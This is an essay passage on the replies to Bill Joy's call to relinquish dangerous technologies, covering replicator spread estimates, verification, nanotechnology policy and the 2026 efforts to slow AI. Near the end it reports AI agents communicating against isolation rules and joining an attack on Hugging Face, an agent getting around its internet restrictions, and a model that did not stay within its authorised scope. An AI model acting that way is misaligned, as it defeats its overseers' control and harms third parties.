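Joy took his main historical lesson from the atomic bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos began work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work, argued for continuing because the United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons before it began its own work. Joy thought momentum was the more likely reason, since the first test was nearly ready. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and within ten years both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that people must decide what to give up before a race begins.

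Joy cited two estimates to show how much was at stake. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving, and the philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more. He did not mention that Leslie's estimate covered the next five centuries. If the danger were the same in every century, 30 per cent over that period would be about 7 per cent a century, which is still alarming but far from an emergency by 2030.

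Joy rejected two alternatives before proposing his own. One was for people to leave Earth using probes that would travel from star to star. But most people would stay behind, the dangers might follow those who left, and the probes would be self-replicating robots, which Joy feared.

The other alternative was to build shields. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the living world that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against robots or engineered diseases would have similar problems, and that nobody could build them in time. He also recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American plan to stop Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of the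 missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense.

Replication makes leaks more serious. If a shield destroyed all but one in a million of Drexler's replicators and then stopped, the survivors would need only 20 doublings to recover, which would take less than six hours. The shield would have to stay on permanently and destroy replicators faster than they could multiply. Immune systems do this every day, so it is possible. Joy was wrong to say that "nothing could prevent" a shield from attacking the wrong target, because most people never develop an autoimmune disease. His worry is still reasonable, because a species can survive immune failures in many individuals, but there is only one biosphere.

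Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes well beyond a ban on weapons. He acknowledged that open access to knowledge is a basic value of Western societies, but thought it should give way if it led to extinction.

### Treaties, inspectors and oaths

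In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explained that these weapons took an enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so a country that developed them would be helping its enemies. Governments extended the commitment in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would be the next step towards "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies", though he admitted that the Senate's recent rejection of a treaty banning nuclear tests showed how hard that would be.

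The reasoning applies well to anything that is hard to invent and easy to copy, such as a dangerous microbe or a piece of software. But the treaties are a weaker precedent for giving up knowledge than Joy suggested, because they prohibit weapons and leave scientists free to study microbes and chemicals for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union also violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention after signing it, by secretly expanding a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

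Joy thought verification would be difficult but not impossible, and that it becomes harder as permitted and forbidden work become more alike. Nuclear weapons were fairly easy to monitor because tests are conspicuous and instruments can measure radioactivity. For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as buildings, and companies would have to show inspectors their secrets in return for new intellectual property protection. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

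A rough example shows how much it matters that forbidden work looks like permitted work. Suppose 100,000 laboratories do permitted work and ten do forbidden work. If inspectors recognise forbidden work 95 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the innocent laboratories, they will have about 1,010 suspects, of which nine or ten are guilty. Unless they could investigate the suspects cheaply, false alarms would overwhelm the system.

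Joy wanted a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". But the biological convention had no inspectors, and in 2000 governments were still negotiating over whether to create any. The chemical convention was a better model because its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants as well as military sites. It depends on lists of particular chemicals, however, and Joy gave no comparable list for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He never specified which research people should give up, so it is difficult to judge what would be lost under his proposal or whether inspectors could enforce it.

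He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He was answering the physicist Hans Bethe, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. A code would work better against organisations than against individuals. If each of 50 people on a forbidden project had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Somebody working alone has no colleagues to report him, and much of Joy's alarm was about what individuals would be able to do.

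The greatest difficulty with giving up GNR, which Joy conceded, was that corporations were doing almost all of the development, for products that people wanted. More than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other organisms. GNR's civilian and military uses were also hard to separate. A country that gave up robotics or genetic engineering would lose medicines, profits and jobs to its competitors, a greater sacrifice than giving up anthrax bombs, which governments would rather not use.

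Moravec had argued that the same pressure from rivals meant people could not stop. Joy agreed that an arms race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was perhaps the greatest risk and would be very hard to end. But he noted that people in 2000 were driven by habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know, and did not face an implacable enemy as the Manhattan Project scientists had. Unlike Moravec, he thought this left them a choice. Joy's view is more convincing for technologies with few legitimate users, such as biological weapons, but he did not explain how a company could safely stop while its competitors continued.

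Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, agreed with Joy that self-replication was a profound challenge, but thought he had paid too little attention to how society would shape it. Joy applied his principle to his own work, which was still to make software more reliable. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous, and that he could now imagine that day coming.

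## Replies to Joy and what became of his proposal

John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, replied to Joy with Paul Duguid, his co-author on a book about how people use information technology. They argued that Joy saw the danger of runaway technology clearly but missed what could slow it, because he looked at technology apart from the society around it. Other critics doubted that replicators could spread unnoticed, that machines would evolve as Moravec expected, or that people could give up knowledge without doing more harm than good.

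### Society's brakes

Brown and Duguid's main historical example was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that reactors the size of a typewriter would soon power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Langer had not accounted for the technical problems, protesters, regulators and rival fuel producers that got in the way.

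They thought the same was happening to genetically modified food. European regulators were obstructing it, Indian protesters were attacking seed companies, and some farmers had uprooted their crops for fear that nobody would buy them. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing an engineered maize called StarLink, and was spending hundreds of millions on crops that StarLink had contaminated. But these obstacles were weaker than they looked in 2001. Farmers now grow engineered crops on about 200 million hectares, mostly in the Americas, although public opposition has kept them out of most European fields.

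Brown and Duguid argued that nothing replicates itself without a suitable environment, and that people can often change the environment. They compared replicators to *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading off France and California. People, unlike the native seaweeds it smothered, could organise against it. Californian divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and poisoned them with chlorine soon after finding them in 2000, and the state declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006. In the Mediterranean, the authorities let it spread for years until it covered too much of the seabed to remove, so the ability to organise is a defence only if people use it early.

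Brown and Duguid also warned against exaggerating a threat. Malthus's arithmetic implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and the food supply only nine times larger. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Meanwhile, Malthus's argument helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Brown and Duguid feared that alarm about technology might similarly make people willing to give up civil liberties. This is a fair worry about Joy's proposal, since he accepted that inspection would greatly reduce privacy.

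Brown and Duguid were least convincing about robots. They reported that experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale of zero to five. They thought artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until machines could, among themselves, hold a debate, join a union or engineer a cartel. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This was far from a cartel, but it was a kind of organisation that Brown and Duguid thought machines lacked.

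Moravec gave a more Darwinian version of the argument about defences on 1 April 2000, at a Stanford debate organised by the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He said the first self-reproducing organisms must have had no immune systems, and that defences evolved once some organisms began to eat others. He expected societies to develop defences against dangerous technologies in the same way. If somebody released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had created it.

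The Covid-19 pandemic supports Moravec's reply, including his expectation that there might be considerable damage first. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but by then about 1.6 million people had died of confirmed infections. A worse disease might leave less time. Moravec's other example, dynamite, is weaker. He pointed out that the knowledge of how to make it spreads from person to person, but somebody still has to make each stick, whereas Joy was worried about weapons that make more of themselves.

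Moravec added that nanotechnology could cancel out biotechnology, and that robotics could evade both, since people could escape disease by ceasing to be biological. That would not help those who wanted to remain biological, whom Joy was trying to protect.

He also thought the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", because a company that makes a process slightly better grows at the expense of its rivals. The trouble engineered food ran into shows that this depends on customers, since a slightly cheaper maize is no advantage if nobody will buy it. But customers can reject only what they recognise as harmful, and most of the improvements Moravec had in mind would be cheaper or better versions of things they already wanted.

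### How fast replicators could spread

Robert Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how quickly tiny machines could convert the living world into copies of themselves, a scenario known as gray goo. He called this process ecophagy in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000).

He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would need about 70 million atoms and would take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The Earth's living things weigh about 5 million billion kilograms and contain enough carbon for about 1.2 million billion kilograms of replicators. A population growing exponentially from a single machine would reach that mass after 76 growth periods, or a little over two hours.

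Spreading around the planet would take longer, about a month for replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second from one starting point. Somebody who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance protects against an accident but not against a determined attacker.

The main limit Freitas found was waste heat. He assumed that the chemistry would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, so converting all living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the replicators did this in two hours, they would give off several hundred times as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun over the same period, and would burn the living matter before they could use it. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to take about 20 months. They would then give off about 9,500 terawatts, nearly 500 times the rate at which humanity uses energy.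 Freitas thought climate scientists would notice this warming, and that faster replicators would be easier to detect.

He also considered replicators that started on something other than living matter.

| Scenario | Source of material and energy | Time | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow consumption of living things | Plants, animals, microbes | About 20 months | 4°C of warming |
| Faster consumption of living things | The same | About 7 months | About 19°C of warming |
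| Airborne "gray dust" | Carbon dioxide and sunlight | 2 days to block the Sun | Dimmer sunlight, dust readings |
| "Gray lichen" on rock | Minerals and sunlight | 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things | Samples of soil and rock |

Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote about the paper on a mailing list in May 2000, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate, but said in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000) that he had several concerns. Hanson's reply quotes him as saying that the 20-month scenario made no sense and that the seven-month one was more plausible. Finney granted that seven months still sounded like quite a bit of warning.

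Peter McCluskey raised a more damaging objection. He suggested that replicators could first cut plants and animals into pieces small enough to kill them and digest the pieces later, which would delay most of the heat. If killing a kilogram of living matter released only 1 megajoule, then by Freitas's formula the replicators could finish the killing in about six days with the same 4°C of warming.

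The gray dust is also harder to catch than Freitas's conclusion suggests. In his calculation, the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight after about 44 hours and all of it about three and a half hours later. Sensitive dust monitors might extend the warning to about 14 hours. Freitas proposed that defensive machines drop a fine net through the whole atmosphere from about a million sites, but a single sweep would take 24 hours. He was right that people could detect the dust early, but they would need to have built the monitors and nets beforehand.

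That is a shield of the kind Joy distrusted, except that Freitas wanted the defensive machines to be unable to copy themselves, so a mistake in their design could not spread. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and replicate on their own. The moratorium would not have covered computer simulations.

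Freitas thought such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident. Drexler and Chris Phoenix went further in their 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, and proposed doing without loose replicators. The machinery would stay fixed inside a factory, like the parts of a printer, and would depend on purified chemicals from outside.

Such a factory could still expand very quickly by making parts for a larger one. A factory weighing a billionth of a gram would need only 40 doublings to reach a kilogram. This growth would be as fast as Joy feared, but it would stop when somebody turned off the supply. Drexler and Phoenix did not claim that the technology as a whole was safe. They thought governments should prohibit anything resembling a runaway replicator, and were more worried about people using molecular factories to make weapons.

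### Lanier and the Darwinian picture

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, attacked the beliefs behind Moravec's forecast and Joy's fear of it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called a set of ideas he thought were common among his colleagues "cybernetic totalism". They included the belief that people are only patterns of information, and that Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best account of all creativity and culture. He thought the forecasts of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler followed from these ideas.

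Lanier accepted that natural selection had produced people. But nobody knew how to write a program that could design its own successors, and he thought it was intellectually lazy to suppose that software would somehow evolve the ability by itself. He also argued that real computers, unlike the ideal machines of theory, break for obscure reasons and are hard to improve because of old design decisions. According to Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), the version in *Wired* had a subtitle about how "stupid software" would save the future from "neo-Darwinian machines".

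The objection about evolution mostly doesn't apply to Moravec's argument, since he expected engineers to build the first intelligent robots and selection mainly to decide which of the finished machines would prevail. The objection about software was stronger, because it explains why computers fast enough to match the brain did not immediately produce useful household robots. But Lanier also wrote in 2000 that there was no evidence people could write software that would start a chain of self-improvement. By 2025, a program called the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own code to do better on some tasks, though people still chose the tests.

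In a later passage on Edge, the website that first published the essay, Lanier applied the same argument to Joy's fears. He argued that bad software would keep the more extravagant biological technologies, including near-immortality, expensive. Roughly speaking, if these ever became cheap, the horrific biological weapons that Joy feared would too. This is a fairly good reason to expect a delay, but not permanent safety, because the argument depends on software staying bad.

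In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if a judge cannot tell it from a human being. Lanier pointed out that a computer could also pass because the judge had become less intelligent. He gave the example of Americans who borrow money they do not need because a simple program will then give them a better credit rating. This is a small case of the dependence that Kaczynski described, but without an intelligent machine.

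Kurzweil answered Lanier in *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge. He agreed that subjective experience mattered and remarked that Joy, unlike Lanier, did not always seem to have another half to his manifesto.

The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel raised a different objection to Moravec in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (May 2000), a passage-by-passage reply to Joy's essay. He accused Moravec of posing a false choice between people and robots, since anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it could also improve their own. This may be true eventually, but software is easy to copy and alter, unlike a living brain, so the machines would probably improve first.

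### Narrower limits

Kurzweil and Joy often appeared together as the optimist and the pessimist. In remarks published in Partisan Review (2002), Kurzweil said that he recognised the dangers too, and that many people played them down. He described a Harvard discussion in which a Nobel-winning biologist said that runaway nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that this was right at the current rate of progress, but he thought the rate was doubling every ten years.

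On that assumption, a hundred years of progress at the 2002 rate would take about 30 years, and about 60 years' worth should have happened by 2026. Nobody has yet built even a simple general-purpose assembler, so the biologist's estimate looks more accurate than Kurzweil's for this technology.

Kurzweil wanted to give up much less than Joy proposed. He told the science committee of the House of Representatives in April 2003 that abandoning whole fields would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported heavy spending on defences and bans on a few specific things, mainly machines that could replicate in the natural environment. He thought the struggle against computer viruses showed that defences could keep up. That comparison is not very reassuring, because people can wipe an infected computer and start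 again, which they could not do with the natural environment.

He also favoured what the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle called a broadcast architecture, in which a central computer sends replicators the instructions for copying themselves. The replicators do not store these instructions, so they stop copying when the broadcast stops. They also cannot evolve, because they have nowhere to store a change that they could pass on to their copies.

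The Foresight Institute took a similar approach in its guidelines on molecular nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Merkle, traces the guidelines to discussions in the 1990s and dates the formal version to 1999–2000. Under the guidelines, replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment, any copying of information should be free of errors, and designers should avoid letting the machines evolve. The guidelines are voluntary, and a malicious designer could ignore them. They are a more targeted response to Moravec's argument than Joy's proposal, because they would remove the conditions that selection requires and leave the rest of the technology alone.

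The physicist Freeman Dyson replied to Joy in 2003, in a New York Review of Books essay that also reviewed *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about swarming nanorobots. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) described the essay as a libertarian response. Dyson first calculated, according to *Dyson On Grey Goo, Bioterrorism, and Censorship*, a reader's summary by Phronesis, that machines the size of red blood cells could swim through air at no more than 2 millimetres a second and collect no more than 20 billionths of a watt from sunlight, so they could not chase anybody. This does not rule out Freitas's replicators, which would travel on the wind.

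Dyson took engineered diseases much more seriously, but he thought Joy had ignored how well biologists had regulated themselves. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. Laboratories complied, and the work resumed under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Dyson also quoted John Milton's 1644 attack on book censorship to argue that suppressing knowledge does more harm than good.

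Asilomar is a good precedent for caution, but the moratorium linked to it lasted less than a year, and biologists then did nearly all the experiments they had postponed. The field was also small and depended heavily on public money, so a few hundred people and their funders could enforce an agreement.

### What governments concluded

When the April 2000 issue of *Wired* came out, Smith (2000) responded with *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a post to a mailing list for people who hoped to transcend human limits. Smith predicted that once the issues became widely known, an overwhelming majority of people would share Joy's wish to prevent humanity's end. Politicians took up the subject, but focused mainly on gray goo.

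In December 2003 President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years. In the Act, Congress asked the National Research Council to consider whether the country needed guidelines on self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defences against them. Joy's essay had raised similar concerns. The council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well molecule-by-molecule manufacturing could ever work. Its safety advice dealt mostly with the effects of very small particles on health and the environment.

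In June 2003, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology, soon after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about gray goo, a phrase he later denied using. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in building them. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that industry avoid releasing them until more was known about their effects.

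Both reviews reached reasonable conclusions about nanotechnology in the near term, and nothing since has contradicted them. But they examined the least likely of Joy's dangers. Neither was about engineered organisms, which needed no breakthrough in self-replication because organisms already reproduce. Neither government gave up any of the technologies Joy warned about, and the United States has since spent more than $40 billion on its national nanotechnology programme.

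### What Joy and the biologists did next

Joy repeated his warning in "Forfeiting the Future", which Resurgence's *Author Profile* lists for autumn 2001. In October 2005 scientists published the complete genetic sequence of the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Within days Joy and Kurzweil called the decision to publish it extremely foolish in "Recipe for Destruction", a New York Times article that was Joy's most specific later statement. They wanted international agreements to keep such sequences private and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against engineered viruses.

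By early 2006 Joy had become an investor at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which announced a $200 million fund for pandemic and biological defence at that time. In 2000 he had argued that nobody could build defences against engineered diseases in time. He seems to have moved towards Kurzweil's position on defence, while Kurzweil had accepted that some knowledge should stay secret.

Joy and Ray Kurzweil objected in 2005 to the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genetic sequence, but it is still public. In late 2011 American advisers asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The advisers reversed most of that advice a few months later, and the papers appeared in full. Governments have found it easier to withhold money than information. From 2014 to 2017 the United States paused funding for certain experiments that could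 make flu and coronaviruses more dangerous, and it suspended funding for such work again in 2025.

Biologists came closest to relinquishment with mirror life. The molecules of living things have a consistent handedness, and chemists can make mirror images of many of them. A bacterium built entirely from mirror-image molecules might escape the immune systems and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell.

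This fits Joy's proposal closely. The scientists identified a replicator that might spread unchecked in nature, and asked people to give it up before anyone knew how to make it. But they asked people to give up much less than Joy did, since nobody was selling mirror bacteria and the scientists thought research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, should continue.

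Later readers have paid more attention to the part of Joy's essay about intelligent machines. In 2015 the Canadian science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer reposted a newspaper article he had written in response to Joy 15 years earlier. In *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, Sawyer (2015) still thought conscious AI could endanger humanity's existence, but not that it inevitably would. A reader replied that AI would already control most mining and manufacturing, so it would have no reason to fight people and would mostly leave them alone, as people do mice. This comparison is less reassuring than the reader intended, because people build on fields with little regard for the mice living there.

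### The 2026 calls to slow AI

In July 2026 an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

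Joy wanted developers to give up the most dangerous technologies altogether, while Amodei asked them only to take more time over a technology they would still build. Both proposals relied on outsiders being able to check what companies were doing. Checking is easier under Amodei's proposal because training the most advanced AI, unlike the work Joy feared, takes huge quantities of specialised chips and large facilities that an inspector could hardly miss. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation drew about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

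The advantage disappears after training. A finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Like the biological weapons Joy described, it is hard to create and easy to duplicate. Slowing training is therefore far more useful than trying to control finished models.

Joy did not solve the problem of how one company can stop while its rivals continue, and the problem remains. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the pressure Moravec described at Stanford. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

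Companies have nevertheless stopped work when something went wrong. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused most work on its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Moravec's estimate that the chance of stopping was essentially zero was too low, at least for short periods. But these were delays, since OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

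Governments have done less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reported that Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Joy had wanted countries to agree on limits before a race began, but these talks began with the race well under way, and neither government has offered to slow down.
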